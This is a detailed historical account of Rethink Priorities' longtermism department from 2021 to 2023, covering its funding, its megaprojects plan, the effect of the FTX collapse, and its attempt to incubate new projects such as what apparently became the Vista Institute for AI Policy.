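# Rethink Priorities' longtermism department, 2021–2022, and what became of its two teams

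## How the department began and why it had two teams

Rethink Priorities (RP) is a research organisation that Peter Wildeford and Marcus Davis founded in 2018. It is part of the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its staff have studied subjects as varied as insect farming, lead poisoning and nuclear war. One of its departments worked on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Much of that work concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. In November 2021 the department had two researchers. A year later it had 19 people in two teams, one for AI governance and strategy and one for everything else. The AI team became a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in 2023. The other team tried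 to launch new projects and stopped after about eight months.

Nearly all the public evidence about the department comes from RP itself, in annual reviews that are also fundraising appeals and in staff members' answers on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site. The few outside judgements were made early on.

### RP and its theory of change

Wildeford and Davis had considered starting an organisation for some years, and their first request for funding failed. They went ahead with $12,500 of their own money and a six-month trial (Rethink Priorities, 2022). The project was legally part of another charity, Rethink Charity, until July 2020, when RP became an independent non-profit with its own board. In the early years the staff worked mainly on animal welfare, where good research seemed scarce and campaigning groups lacked evidence about which programmes worked. That work attracted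 money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA causes since renamed Coefficient Giving, and from EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants from them.

RP's theory of change, meaning how it expects its work to achieve its goals, depends on influencing other people's decisions. EA funders and organisations allocate hundreds of millions of dollars and millions of working hours a year, so a study that moves a little of that to a better use could be worth far more than it costs. Rethink Priorities (2021) described three ways RP tries to influence these decisions. As a consultancy, it does work commissioned by particular organisations. As a research institute, it follows agendas set by its own staff. As a think tank, it tries to inform public policy. Unlike commissioned work, self-chosen projects require the researchers to find a reader who has a decision to make.

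RP's leaders acknowledged that results are hard to measure under any of these headings, and described the organisation as usually "a step or two removed from direct work". A staff member pointed out a second weakness when Rethink Priorities took questions on the EA Forum in November 2021. If RP multiplies what the rest of the movement achieves, its value depends on how much the movement achieves. RP also drew most of its money and almost all of its recruits from the movement.

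### The relaunch of late 2020

Luisa Rodriguez, who studied nuclear war, led RP's longtermist research and did essentially all of it until 2020. She left early that year for another research organisation and later joined RP's board. Longtermism took up 8% of RP's time in 2020. In its end-of-year review, Rethink Priorities (2020) announced that it would relaunch the work and named the people it had hired to do so.

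Linch Zhang, who had joined in October, had worked on COVID-19 forecasts with University of Oxford researchers and ranked among the top 100 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Michael Aird came from longtermist research at two smaller organisations and at first split the week evenly between RP and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Aird later gave two reasons for choosing RP. EA had more money and willing people than it had managers and organisations able to use them, and RP looked unusually good at growing without letting its standards drop. Of RP's two heads, Wildeford took longtermism, surveys and research on the EA movement, and Davis took animal welfare.

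RP counted three longtermist hires, but it is less clear who the third was. The 2020 review also listed a project for the economist David Rhys Bernard on how reliably anyone can influence the long-term future, but a funder assessing the team a few months later listed another economist, David Reinstein, instead. By November 2021 RP listed only Aird and Zhang under longtermism.

Money was short at first. In December 2020 Rethink Priorities had about $121,000 in hand that donors had restricted to longtermism, and wanted another $403,000 to $414,000. The staff member who forecast RP's fundraising thought longtermism likelier than the other areas to miss its target, because the team was new, had published little apart from Rodriguez's work and lacked a well-vetted research plan. (The same person had decided by December that the forecasts were too gloomy.)

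One of the first grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund, the part of EA Funds that pays for longtermist projects. It gave RP $70,000, with a payout date of 2 April 2021. This was a quarter of what RP had requested, which implies a request of about $280,000. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, explained the grant in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) report. The proposals covered such different topics that Bergal assessed the team much like several independent researchers, and found them new and promising enough to be worth a year's pay "to see what they produce".

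RP had proposed three areas: global security, forecasting, and polling on how to present longtermist ideas and policies to the public. Bergal was most enthusiastic about the polling, for which there was "a clear and pressing need", and thought the value of the other two would depend heavily on details the application did not give. Aird and Zhang spent most of 2021 on global security and forecasting.

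### Nuclear risk, forecasting and a lapsed agenda

Aird took up nuclear risk. RP had planned to finish a project on how large the danger from nuclear war is and how far international treaties could reduce it. Aird added a forecasting tournament with Metaculus, in which participants put probabilities on questions about nuclear weapons, and by November was calling the work a "sprawling series of projects". Zhang studied how accurate forecasts are on the questions that matter to effective altruists and how to improve their accuracy. Both also supervised or planned work by the interns RP took on that year.

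It is hard to find a decision that changed because of any of this work. In its list of results for 2021, Rethink Priorities credited its animal welfare team with moving several million dollars towards better approaches in the European Union. For nuclear risk, it reported only that staff had engaged with relevant organisations and funders, and for forecasting, that it had provided analyses to the EA community and related communities. That isn't damning after one year of work by two people, one of them part-time.

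Aird also had a larger plan for the department. Aird (2021), in *Politics, Policy, and Security from a Broad Longtermist Perspective*, a draft research agenda last updated on 3 October, proposed work on these topics:

- war and the technology used to fight it
- how countries deal and cooperate with one another
- how to build better institutions and make better policy
- the protection and spread of democracy
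- authoritarian rule and lasting dystopias
- China, as a source of both dangers and openings

The questions under these headings included how often international tensions escalate into war and whether a world government would make permanent authoritarian rule more likely.

The case for the agenda rested on a distinction between targeted and broad longtermism. The targeted approach is to choose a few dangers, such as AI or nuclear war, and work on them directly. The broad approach is to make good decisions more likely over the coming decades without betting on which decisions will matter most. People who take the broad approach are interested in what longtermists call risk factors, which are conditions such as war or economic stagnation that can make an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing one. Aird thought that nobody could yet say how much weight each approach deserved,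 that longtermists were putting most of their effort into the targeted one, and that no organisation had more than a couple of longtermist researchers covering a range of broad topics. RP could fill the gap because its longtermists were early in their careers and had not specialised. It also tended to gather and quantify existing evidence, which suits subjects that political scientists and historians have already written a lot about.

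Aird also listed objections. The questions might have little bearing on the most important decisions, might be too hard to answer, or might already have been covered by other researchers. RP might not be able to reach the people in the US government, the United Nations or the Chinese elite who were best placed to act on the answers. Its staff might lack the right skills and credentials, some findings might be dangerous to publish, and the staff's time might do more good elsewhere. Aird replied briefly that RP should give the agenda some staff time anyway, partly because it could plan the research with these objections in mind. That is a reasonable answer to most of the objections but not to the last, because careful planning does not make other uses of the time less valuable.

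The last objection seems to have been decisive. Aird expected to begin work on the agenda in 2022, once the nuclear project was finished, but RP's plan for that year, published about six weeks after the draft, did not include it. Aird's notes on the lessons of the first year, posted in the same November discussion on the EA Forum, suggest why. They included resolutions to start fewer things, to ask whether an important decision-maker would really act on a piece of work, and to concentrate on AI governance because that meant doing what "Luke" found useful. This was presumably Luke Muehlhauser, who handled RP's AI work at Open Philanthropy. The agenda was wide and had no particular client, so it fitted these resolutions badly.

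### Judgements in 2021

In June 2021 Nuño Sempere, in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, tried to assess a range of groups, but concluded that it was too early to evaluate RP's longtermists. RP had so few longtermist staff that an evaluation would have been of Zhang and Aird as individuals, and neither had been there long enough for their output to be representative. Bergal had reasoned similarly two months earlier. Sempere took RP's strong record on invertebrate welfare as a good sign for the quality of its future longtermist research, but expected that research to be somewhat weaker because the earlier work had been foundational for its field in a way that would be hard to match. Sempere left open how many people RP would have producing high-quality longtermist research by 2025. Sempere was writing from outside RP, though Ozzie Gooen, who commented on the draft, sat on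 RP's board.

When asked in November about RP's comparative advantage, one of the two longtermism researchers named the animal welfare research and called the longtermist and global health work "comparatively more junior and less proven".

That autumn RP also interviewed leaders and decision-makers at EA organisations that used its research or that it hoped would. RP estimated that it had helped about half of them improve at least one important decision. It had not yet helped about a quarter, because the relationship was new and RP had produced nothing relevant to them, and it had failed to be useful to the remaining quarter in the way it had hoped. Some interviewees complained that researchers spent a lot of time on analysis that turned out not to matter to any decision.

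These figures cover the whole of RP, which spent 61% of its time that year on animals, and can't be broken down to show how the longtermism department did. RP conducted the interviews itself, didn't say how many people it interviewed, and called the conclusions tentative because some conversations were still to come. But it probably wasn't just flattering itself, since it reported failing a quarter of its intended users.

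### From two researchers to two teams

The division into two teams began with a contract from Open Philanthropy for AI governance research that might inform its own grants on AI policy. Open Philanthropy lists the contract at $612,185, after an update in March 2022, and dates its first support for RP's work in this area to July 2021. RP began hiring for an AI team, and that autumn it was also recruiting for longtermism more generally.

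According to the plan RP published in November, the department's main focus would be a team of permanent researchers and rotating fellows working on AI governance on behalf of Open Philanthropy. This team therefore had a subject, a paying client and a likely reader before it had most of its staff. RP had not yet decided what the rest of the department would work on. It would "figure out possible additional research directions", which might mean continuing with nuclear risk and forecasting or trying something new.

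According to Zhang, RP did no biosecurity work because nobody the department had hired knew the field or had a strong interest in it, and no major stakeholder had asked for it. Specialists, in turn, didn't apply because they saw no biosecurity work at RP. Zhang had tried to fix this by recruiting an intern with the right background but had not found one. AI governance had not had this problem because a funder asked for work on it.

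Both teams took shape between late 2021 and autumn 2022. Zhang's review, written for Rethink Priorities (RP) at the end of 2022, describes how the General Longtermism team, the non-AI side, formed. Zhang led it from January 2022. Renan Araújo, Ben Snodin and Max Räuker joined in February, Marie Buhl in August, and three more research fellows in September. Räuker had left in May to work on AI governance. By then the team had found a first direction, large longtermist projects that the FTX Future Fund, a new fund backed by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, might pay for. The two teams grew from RP hiring in two directions around a couple of longtermists, not from a large department splitting.

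RP as a whole was growing fast over the same period:

| Year | RP staff | Full-time equivalents | RP spending | Share of time on longtermism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16 | 13 | about $833,000 | 8% |
| 2021 | 28 | 24.75 | about $2.1 million | 23% |
| 2022 | 58 | 55 | about $7.5 million | 36% |

The shares RP reported for 2021 add up to 109%, so the 23% is approximate. Even so, longtermism grew from a side interest to match animal welfare, with each taking 36% of the time in 2022. RP said that spending was roughly proportional to time that year. On that basis, the department cost about $2.7 million, or a little less, because the $7.5 million also includes spending on special projects.

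The department grew from three people at the start of 2022 to 19 in November, with 12 in the AI team and seven in Zhang's General Longtermism team. The 19 include fellows, research assistants and temporary contractors, so the total isn't directly comparable with RP's 58 permanent staff. In the General Longtermism team, four people were permanent and three were fellows on temporary terms. Most of the seven joined during the year, so the team averaged only about five full-time equivalents from January to November. RP took on fellows partly to train them for jobs elsewhere in the field, but in late 2022 it had not yet evaluated how well this was working.

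## The General Longtermism team in 2022: looking for large projects to launch

The General Longtermism team's main aim for 2022 was to help create "longtermist megaprojects" faster and better. The team used this term for projects with a decent chance of reducing existential risk while spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Its second aim was to clarify which intermediate goals longtermists should pursue, meaning changes they might want to see within 5 to 20 years. In the end-of-year review for Rethink Priorities, Zhang admitted that in practice the team had mostly worked on "somewhat scalable" projects, far smaller than megaprojects, and had taken up research questions as they arose if they seemed important enough.

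### Why large projects

In January 2022, *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects* (Aird, 2022) argued that effective altruists were overlooking large projects that did less good per dollar but far more in total. Aird thought this was because they had spent years with little money looking for the most good per dollar, and had kept the habit now that they had more. Aird also warned against valuing a project for the amount of money it can absorb.

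A commenter on Aird's post gave a numerical example. Suppose the movement has $2 billion. Project Alpha costs $100,000 and produces 1,000 units of good. Project Beta costs $100 million and produces 200,000 units. Any money left over goes to a fallback that produces one unit for every $2,000. The movement can fund each project only once, but for $200,000 a researcher can find a second Alpha or a second Beta. Alpha produces five times as much good per dollar as Beta, but a second Alpha would use almost none of the money. Finding one brings the total to about 1.15 million units, while finding a second Beta brings it to about 1.30 million. (The commenter gives 1.35 million for the second case, which seems to be a slip.) The second Beta has this advantage only if the movement has enough money to fund it.

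The team tried three ways of getting projects started. The main one was to pick the 5 to 10 best ideas and then recruit founders for them. The team also planned to find promising founders first and then match them to ideas, and to give operational support to organisations that others had created.

### From a few hundred ideas to 13 short studies

The team collected a few hundred ideas from existing lists, conversations with experts and its own brainstorming. It removed duplicates and ideas that were vague, clearly low in impact or hard to scale, which left slightly more than 100. Buhl and Araújo, with some help from colleagues, then quickly scored these on five factors:

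- impact at scale
- tractability, or how feasible it is to make progress
- downside risk
- the team's comparative advantage
- cost

An idea's total was the weighted sum of its scores on each factor. Rethink Priorities (2023) explained that the team grouped the ideas by their average rank and by how much the scorers disagreed. Wide disagreement could be a reason to study an idea further.

RP published a list of the ideas' titles but kept most of the scoring work private, so the example below uses invented projects, scores and weights. Scores run from 1 to 10 and higher is always better, so a cheap project scores high on cost.

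| Invented example | Impact | Tractability | Downside risk | Team's advantage | Cost | Total, weights A | Total, weights B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 40% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Weights B | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 30% | | |
| Network of shelters | 10 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Warning centre | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Student camp | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

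With weights A, the shelters come first and the camp last. Weights B move 20 percentage points from impact to cost, and the order reverses although nobody has changed their mind about any of the projects. A funder with less money might well make that change. Adding up the factors is also questionable in itself, because a project that can't succeed is worthless however large its impact would have been, yet it can still get a respectable total. The model was meant only to decide what to study next, which makes these faults less serious. (Snodin, who led the team in 2023, later doubted that it had been the right method even for that.)

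Ideas that scored well, divided the scorers or otherwise looked interesting went on to a "speedrun", a short study by a junior researcher with no expertise in the subject. Zhang said that each speedrun took about 10 hours and that the team originally planned 20. *Scalable longtermist projects*, Rethink Priorities' introduction to the published speedruns, gives 10 to 15 hours each and a plan for more than 20. The researchers had finished 13 when the collapse of FTX made the team stop and reassess. The topics included prizes for AI alignment research, an organisation to audit AI systems, manuals for restarting civilisation, and ways to increase food production quickly in a nuclear winter.

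RP published three of the 13. It held back the others because they were useful mainly inside RP, had grown into larger projects, would take too long to prepare, or had to stay confidential. RP therefore warned readers not to assume that the three were the team's favourites.

One of them was on better protective equipment for pandemics. Buhl, who had no background in natural science, spent about 15 hours on it (Buhl 2023, *Speedrun*). Buhl first estimated that ten senior researchers at $150,000 a year, working for 3 to 10 years, would cost $4.5 million to $15 million, and that prototypes would add $200,000. Buhl thought this looked too low, since the US military research agency DARPA had signed a $19.3 million contract for lighter protective gear. Buhl therefore "somewhat arbitrarily" raised the range to $10–50 million, with a median of $30 million. This excluded the cost of stockpiling the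 equipment or persuading governments to stockpile it.

Buhl relied on two biosecurity specialists to estimate the benefit. They thought such equipment could reduce the risk of a catastrophic pandemic by more than 1% in relative terms. If that risk were 1%, a 1% relative reduction would lower it by 0.01 percentage points, for about $30 million. Buhl's model, which used a range for each input, gave a median cost of $27 million for the same reduction, with a 70% interval from $1.8 million to $260 million.

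An interval that wide can't settle much, and Buhl gave the model little weight. The recommendation was that RP shouldn't try to start a project, mainly because other groups were already working on the problem and knew more about biosecurity. Buhl still thought the idea was about 60% likely to be in the top 20 on the team's list, leaving aside RP's suitability. That seems a sensible result for two days' work, and it shows that the team could use a speedrun to find a reason to drop an idea quickly. In *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk* (June 2023), the team estimated that it had dropped roughly 40% of ideas after 5 to 10 hours of further study in late 2022.

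### Costs and results

From January to November 2022, the team did about 54.5 FTE-months of research work (an FTE-month is one person working full-time for a month). It spent about $721,000, of which $542,000 was direct costs and $179,000 was its share of RP's operations. That comes to roughly $13,200 per FTE-month, most of it pay.

The 13 speedruns took 130 to 195 hours in total, or about one FTE-month. Even allowing for the work on the scoring model, most of the team's time must have gone to other work. The two projects that its staff launched themselves, Condor Camp and EA Pathfinder, were running before the speedruns began in the autumn, so the process at the centre of the plan, at least in its finished form, can't have selected either of them.

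Condor Camp, Araújo's main project, looks for talented students in Brazil who might work on longtermist causes. It held a 10-day pilot workshop in Cusco, Peru, for 13 students chosen for achievements such as medals in international science olympiads. Three months later, according to Rethink Priorities, at least seven of them had gone on to related activities, such as founding Brazil's first EA university group. That's encouraging for a pilot, but there was no comparison group, and students with such records might have found other ambitious things to do anyway. A new director replaced Araújo after a year of further experiments and, in Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation*, described the project as continuing under RP's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity provides a project's legal home and administration.

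Snodin founded EA Pathfinder with Claire Boine to help people with at least five years' professional experience move into work that effective altruists consider important. The project took most of Snodin's time from April to September, which is at most about six FTE-months, or $79,000 at the team's average cost. Snodin then stepped back for personal reasons. By December the project had served or was serving 110 people with career advice, coaching and introductions to employers, and was looking for funding. It also survived, and was later renamed Successif.

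Zhang's searches for founders went less well. The largest idea was for civilisational shelters, where some people could survive a catastrophe such as an extreme pandemic. Zhang wrote private planning documents, looked for someone to lead the work and recommended two grants. One went to Tereza Fildrova, an architect in training who helped organise a shelters meeting called SHELTER Weekend, and the other to an engineer who wanted to explore working on shelters or similar projects. But Zhang didn't find a team fit to lead the full project, and by December thought that building shelters was no longer worth the money, because AI seemed to be advancing fast and longtermists had less to spend. Zhang also described their own record of coordinating cheaper projects of this kind as "mediocre-to-poor" and did not expect to do much more of it.

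The search for a forecasting project began in March, when Zhang (2022) argued in *Early-warning Forecasting Center* that better forecasts over periods of up to about three years could reduce existential risk, even if nobody got better at predicting the distant future. A centre could watch for approaching turning points and give people time to respond. A reader whom Zhang calls Alex D, who had experience in epidemic intelligence and forecasting, responded enthusiastically. The two met weekly to plan an organisation provisionally named Farpoint, which was still seeking funding in December.

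Farpoint doesn't seem to have started under that name. But in June 2023, Rethink Priorities mentioned Dendritic, an early-stage project to plan for and respond to biological catastrophes. Alex Demarsh, probably the same person, was leading it with Sebastian Lodemann. If so, the search helped produce a project, though one with a different purpose.

Some of the speedruns led to deeper studies. Jam Kraprayoon, one of the fellows, examined the case for installing air sterilisation widely, especially ultraviolet light that kills germs indoors. Kraprayoon found the case reasonably convincing, worked on a report with the health advocacy group 1Day Sooner, helped submit a comment to the US Environmental Protection Agency and ran surveys of public attitudes with RP's survey team. RP did not turn the work into a project of its own. Indoor air quality was still on the team's list of promising ideas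 in June 2023, but by then several other organisations were working on it. Buhl's study of support for independent researchers had a similar outcome. An earlier study, by Räuker, produced two ideas for recruiting AI safety researchers, but nobody took them up after Räuker moved to AI governance.

The result with the most money behind it was RP's Special Projects team, created to handle administration for new projects so that their founders could get on with the work. Zhang had urged RP to create the team, but described the main contribution as "just saying that such a team should be created" and said RP's executives and the new team's staff did the rest. The team launched in July 2022, and the General Longtermism team then helped it assess more than 20 applications for fiscal sponsorship.

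One of the first groups it sponsored was Epoch, which studies and forecasts the development of AI. According to Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, an online profile, the team had supported 12 projects by some point after 2023. One was Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The projects' direct costs in 2023 were $5.1 million, about seven times what Zhang's team spent in 2022. The projects were meant to raise their own money and use some of it to pay for the Special Projects team, so the $5.1 million measures demand for the service but is weak evidence of how much good the projects did.

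### The end of the FTX Future Fund

The sums the team had in mind at the start of 2022 made sense largely because of the FTX Future Fund, whose main funder was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the FTX exchange. At the fund's launch, its staff announced that they wanted to run "bold and decisive tests" of ways to give money on a large scale. Rethink Priorities wrote in its November 2022 annual review that it had set up the General Longtermism team "in large part to work with" the fund. Zhang's review, published a month later, discusses the fund's collapse at length but doesn't state this connection as bluntly.

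Rethink Priorities also listed the fund among its donors in mid-2022, and described the new Special Projects team as a way to launch megaprojects that could use the movement's "capital overhang", meaning available money it had no good way to spend. Separately from the job at RP, Zhang was one of the fund's regranters, people outside its staff who could recommend grants. Zhang recommended 16 grants to 10 people and groups. After FTX collapsed in November, the legal and moral status of those grants became uncertain, and Zhang apologised for the trouble they had caused the recipients.

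Zhang estimated that the total money available to effective altruism had fallen to about a quarter of its level at the start of the year. The causes were the FTX collapse and a fall in technology shares. Zhang called the estimate a rough personal impression and had not checked it with large funders, but was right that funding had fallen. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy wrote that its available capital had fallen and that it would have to raise its standard for longtermist grants. With less money available, there was much less reason to favour scale over efficiency.

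The collapse of FTX only partly explains the end of the megaprojects plan. Zhang wrote that the team had already been moving away from expensive projects, because it found good small ones much more easily and because of its members' own preferences. Some people outside the team had also objected to the word "megaproject". Zhang gave this account after the crash, when it was convenient to have already changed course, and RP had still been describing its plans in terms of megaprojects that summer. But the team's projects support Zhang's account. Condor Camp and EA Pathfinder were small and began well before November, and the best ideas the team had found needed millions of dollars, not hundreds of millions.

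The team had enough money from other sources to last until the end of 2023, and RP reported that its longtermism department as a whole had not been notably short of funds in 2022. But the team had lost the expected buyer for its main product. In December, Zhang thought the team would most plausibly either keep looking for new projects to launch, with more attention to small and cost-effective ones, or join the AI Governance and Strategy team and study how to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. Zhang thought continued research on megaprojects, in some revised form, was possible but unlikely.

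### A description without a verdict

Zhang wrote the review mainly for possible employees, funders and collaborators, and chose to describe the team's work without judging whether it had gone well. The review is candid in places, as in its remarks about shelters, and gives costs that many organisations would keep private. But it lists "outputs and outcomes" without estimating their impact, because Zhang expected nearly all the impact, if there was any, to come after 2022 and to require much more work by the team or by others. That is fair for a team less than a year old, but it means readers can't tell from the review whether the team's work was worth the $721,000 it cost.

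Zhang said the team would later evaluate whether it was happy with its year, what its biggest successes were and how it had fallen short. No public evaluation of 2022 seems to have followed. The strategy that Rethink Priorities published in May 2023 explains why the team changed direction, but doesn't assess the earlier work. The closest to an evaluation is a set of personal reflections that Snodin wrote for Rethink Priorities in December 2023, but they cover the team's work from April 2023 onwards, after it had decided to continue launching projects. Snodin also offered to share more detailed internal retrospectives privately.

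## The attempt to incubate new projects in 2023, and why it stopped

After FTX collapsed, the General Longtermism team spent about three months reviewing what to do instead of megaprojects. Every member's first choice was to keep helping people start longtermist projects, but without requiring the projects to be huge. Rethink Priorities published the resulting strategy in May 2023. By then Ben Snodin led the team, and it had renamed itself the Existential Security Team, which described its focus on existential risk slightly better.

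The team thought that launching projects could do a lot of good, that effective altruists had neglected it, and that RP's strong operations staff gave it an advantage. The work would also make RP's longtermist research less dominated by AI governance. From April to October, the team planned to spend 65% of its time on launching projects and 25% on "strategic clarity research", meaning broad questions such as what kind of movement effective altruism should be. It kept the other 10% free for whatever came up.

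As in 2022, the team planned to start some projects from ideas and others from founders. It planned to write up five detailed ideas and take them to a meeting of potential founders that Mike McCormick, who ran a group for such people, hoped to hold that summer. It also wanted to hire one or two "founders in residence" on a salary for 3 to 12 months to develop their own ideas.

Zhang stayed at RP but worked separately on strategic research. According to Zhang's comment on the strategy, Zhang had never really wanted to be a manager, but took the job because effective altruism seemed short of managers and the new team could pursue important projects. Zhang still believed both things, but didn't claim to be an unusually good fit for management.

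The plan lasted about a month. On 12 June, after a team retreat, Snodin announced that the other four would drop the strategic research and the free time and work only on incubation, because the programme was very ambitious for such a small team. They would also launch only AI projects in 2023, because most of their favourite ideas were about AI and a narrower field would let them build expertise and contacts. Some AI projects had also begun to look more feasible, which Snodin later attributed to growing public awareness of the risks.

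This was less erratic than it looks, because the team had been acting on the plan since March. But it removed one of the original reasons for the programme, which was to add variety to a department already working on AI.

### From 300 ideas to one founding team

Incubation had three stages: project research, founder search and founder support. For the research, three people collected about 300 ideas, most of them other people's, and spent about 100 hours comparing them. That is an average of 20 minutes per idea, and no idea got much more than an hour. On 21 June, Marie Buhl and Jam Kraprayoon published 20 of the ideas for Rethink Priorities. They tentatively picked out five as especially promising:

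- better information security at leading AI companies
- agreements among those companies on safety standards and the pace of development
- programmes that bring people into AI policy
- help for researchers who want to move from making AI more capable to making it safer
- finding buyers for technology that protects against pandemics

The list leaves out ideas that were confidential, sensitive or especially risky, so it is an incomplete guide to what the team favoured. The team also attached warnings to some of the ideas it published. It said, for example, that a badly run AI policy programme could spread harmful ideas or damage the reputation of people working on AI safety, and that it would encourage only a few well-placed people to try running one. This was awkward because the team was an incubator and planned to hand its ideas to new founders.

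The team seriously considered 19 ideas from the long list and took four to founder search, according to Snodin. It ran a full, formal search for only one, the AI policy programme, and found one founding team. The founders would try to interest talented university students in the risks from AI and prepare them for careers in US policy.

Rethink Priorities (2023) advertised for founders with a deadline of 25 September. It offered initial funding, help with research and operations, and introductions to funders, but committed only to a pilot. The full-time stipend was $4,500 to $6,500 a month before tax, and RP couldn't sponsor visas. Snodin explained under a funding request on Manifund (2023), a platform for charitable grants, that a temporary research fellow at RP earned $69,000 a year, or $5,750 a month. The head of a new organisation would therefore earn roughly as much as a junior researcher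 at RP, with less certainty about what would come afterwards.

It chose Coby Joseph and Aishwarya Saxena, who had not worked together before. Joseph had founded a university-based non-profit that raised $300,000 for charity over three years. Saxena was a lawyer who had worked on climate and nuclear law and at a legal software start-up. They were due to start in January 2024.

The incubation work also led the team to run an AI advocacy project itself from June. Snodin thought this had done some good, but didn't name the project or give evidence of its effects.

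### The results against the targets

| Target in the May strategy | Result by December 2023 |
|---|---|
| Five detailed project memos by the end of June | Number finished by June not published; four ideas reached founder search during the year |
| One promising project launched by the end of October | Founders due to start in January 2024 |
| One piece of strategic research by the end of October | Dropped in June |
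| 11 public research or project outputs by the end of the year | Apparently only a few, including the list of 20 ideas and a proposal for a group to plan for AI scenarios |

The launch was about two months late, and Snodin acknowledged that the team had fallen behind on or given less priority to everything else. Snodin considered the goals quite ambitious and took the slow progress as only a small to moderate sign that the team was bad at this kind of work. That seems fair for the launch, but it's harder to say the same of the memos, because the team had set itself the June deadline so that it would have something to show potential founders that summer.

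The project took about 2.5 FTE-years of work between April and December. Four people worked on incubation for eight months, except one who started a month late, and the Special Projects team contributed roughly one more person for four months. About five of those 35 person-months went to the advocacy project. At the team's average cost in 2022, the remaining 30 would have cost about $400,000. RP also set aside about $65,000 to start the new project.

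Snodin estimated that five full-time people with similar skills would launch roughly two projects a year. This extrapolates the 2023 rate of one project from 2.5 FTE-years of work, so it rests on a single launch. If launches occurred at random at a constant rate, that result would be statistically compatible, at the 95% level, with anything from one launch in 20 years to 11 a year for a team of five. Eleven is unrealistic, but the low end is conceivable. The rate could also change, because a team might get faster with practice or use up the best ideas. Snodin called the estimate very rough, and it covers only the number of projects, which could differ enormously in value.

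### What happened to the project

Joseph and Saxena planned to spend four to six months designing and running a pilot. RP guaranteed up to $50,000 to pay and support them for up to four months while it looked for other money. Renan Araújo gave another $25,000 for venues and similar costs, as recorded in Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*. Araújo came from the team that had proposed the project and would help oversee it, and disclosed this. The grant is therefore little evidence of what outsiders thought of the idea.

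The project probably became the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which supports research and teaching on AI law and policy. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* (2024) lists Vista among the projects RP supported in 2024. Granted AI's *Vista Institute for AI Policy Fellowship*, a grants directory entry, names RP as Vista's fiscal sponsor, and RP was also the pilot's fiscal sponsor. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Renan Araujo* lists Vista among the organisations Araújo advises. This evidence is circumstantial, but the sponsor, the adviser and the general subject all match.

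If so, the project lasted. Open Philanthropy's *The Vista Institute for AI Policy* records a grant of $846,265, more than 30 times what Araújo had given for the pilot. Granted AI's *Vista Institute AI Policy Fellowship for AI Governance and Policy Research* counts two research fellows at Vista in autumn 2024 and at least seven in autumn 2025. In April 2026, Vista led a two-day simulation on AI and national security for law students and staff, according to Drexel Kline School of Law's *AI Policy Simulation with the Vista Institute for AI Policy* (2026).

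Vista's emphasis on law schools and research with law professors differs somewhat from the original plan, which was mainly to steer students towards jobs in Congress, government agencies and Washington think tanks. Judging whether the project achieved that aim would require figures on where its students went and where they would have gone otherwise. Still, Vista survived for more than two years and won a large grant, which is a better result than the team could have known about when it decided to stop.

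### Money and funders' doubts

In December 2023, Snodin gave three main reasons for moving away from incubation: the funding situation, the difficulty of AI projects and a shortage of strong founders. These were personal views, and Snodin held most of them with low confidence.

Snodin had expected money to be tight after FTX, but it was even tighter. Funders had set a higher bar and took longer to answer applications. RP as a whole also found fundraising harder that year, according to a copy of its annual summary on Longterm Wiki. Creating new organisations is less useful when existing ones are short of money, because a new project may compete with them for the same grants.

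Funders were also more sceptical about incubation than Snodin had realised. They were not sure that the field needed more projects rather than better ones, or that it works well to give founders an idea instead of letting them find their own. They also didn't find the team's experience very compelling, and doubted that the team would be good at finding really strong founders. More money in the field would not have resolved these last two doubts. Snodin added that the team had not tried every source of funding before changing course, so it is unclear whether it could have found funding elsewhere.

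One such discussion was public and followed the team's request on Manifund (2023) for money to hire a founder in residence. Austin Chen, who handled grants at Manifund, was interested in the team's approach but knew of no outstanding technology company that had begun this way. Chen thought that Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, did fine by finding the people first and then giving them ideas. Snodin replied that longtermist projects might differ from companies and that it was better to test the model than to theorise further, but the team never ran the test. Chen's example of Charity Entrepreneurship counts against founders in residence, but also against the funders' worry about handing people ideas.

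Snodin predicted that funding for AI risk projects would improve significantly in one to two years, or by about the end of 2025. This looks broadly right. In a job advertisement that cites its 2024 giving, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) described an 11-person AI governance team that aimed to give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In 2026, it was looking for staff who could identify organisations that ought to exist and "find or develop the founders to build them". A grantmaker in the field also published *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on*.

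In these statements, funders said what they wanted to pay for. They did not report how much they paid or promise money to an independent incubator. Coefficient Giving seems to have wanted its own staff to do some of an incubator's work. Snodin had written in the comments on the December post that grantmaking in which the funder seeks out projects "is a bit like incubation". A team that had waited two years might have found more money for its founders, but it might also have found a funder doing part of its work.

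### AI projects and the people to run them

Snodin still thought it had been right to concentrate on AI, but found that AI projects were harder for the team to incubate. Most had no product to sell and no quick way to find out whether they were working, so business experience was less relevant. Founders needed to know the field and the people in it. They also had to care strongly about reducing the risks, because a careless project could do harm. This made experienced entrepreneurs from outside effective altruism, one of the groups the team had hoped to recruit, much less suitable.

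The team itself had a similar problem. Its members were generalists, mostly early in their careers, and compared with others in each field, they knew less about AI risk than about, say, helping civilisation recover from a disaster. Many of the ideas they considered also didn't need a new organisation. A new research agenda, for example, might only need an existing group to take it up. A commenter on Snodin's post had reached a similar view and suggested using incubation skills inside larger think tanks, which already have staff, money and a reputation. The fact that many ideas didn't need a new organisation is probably the most convincing explanation for stopping, since it would apply even if funding recovered.

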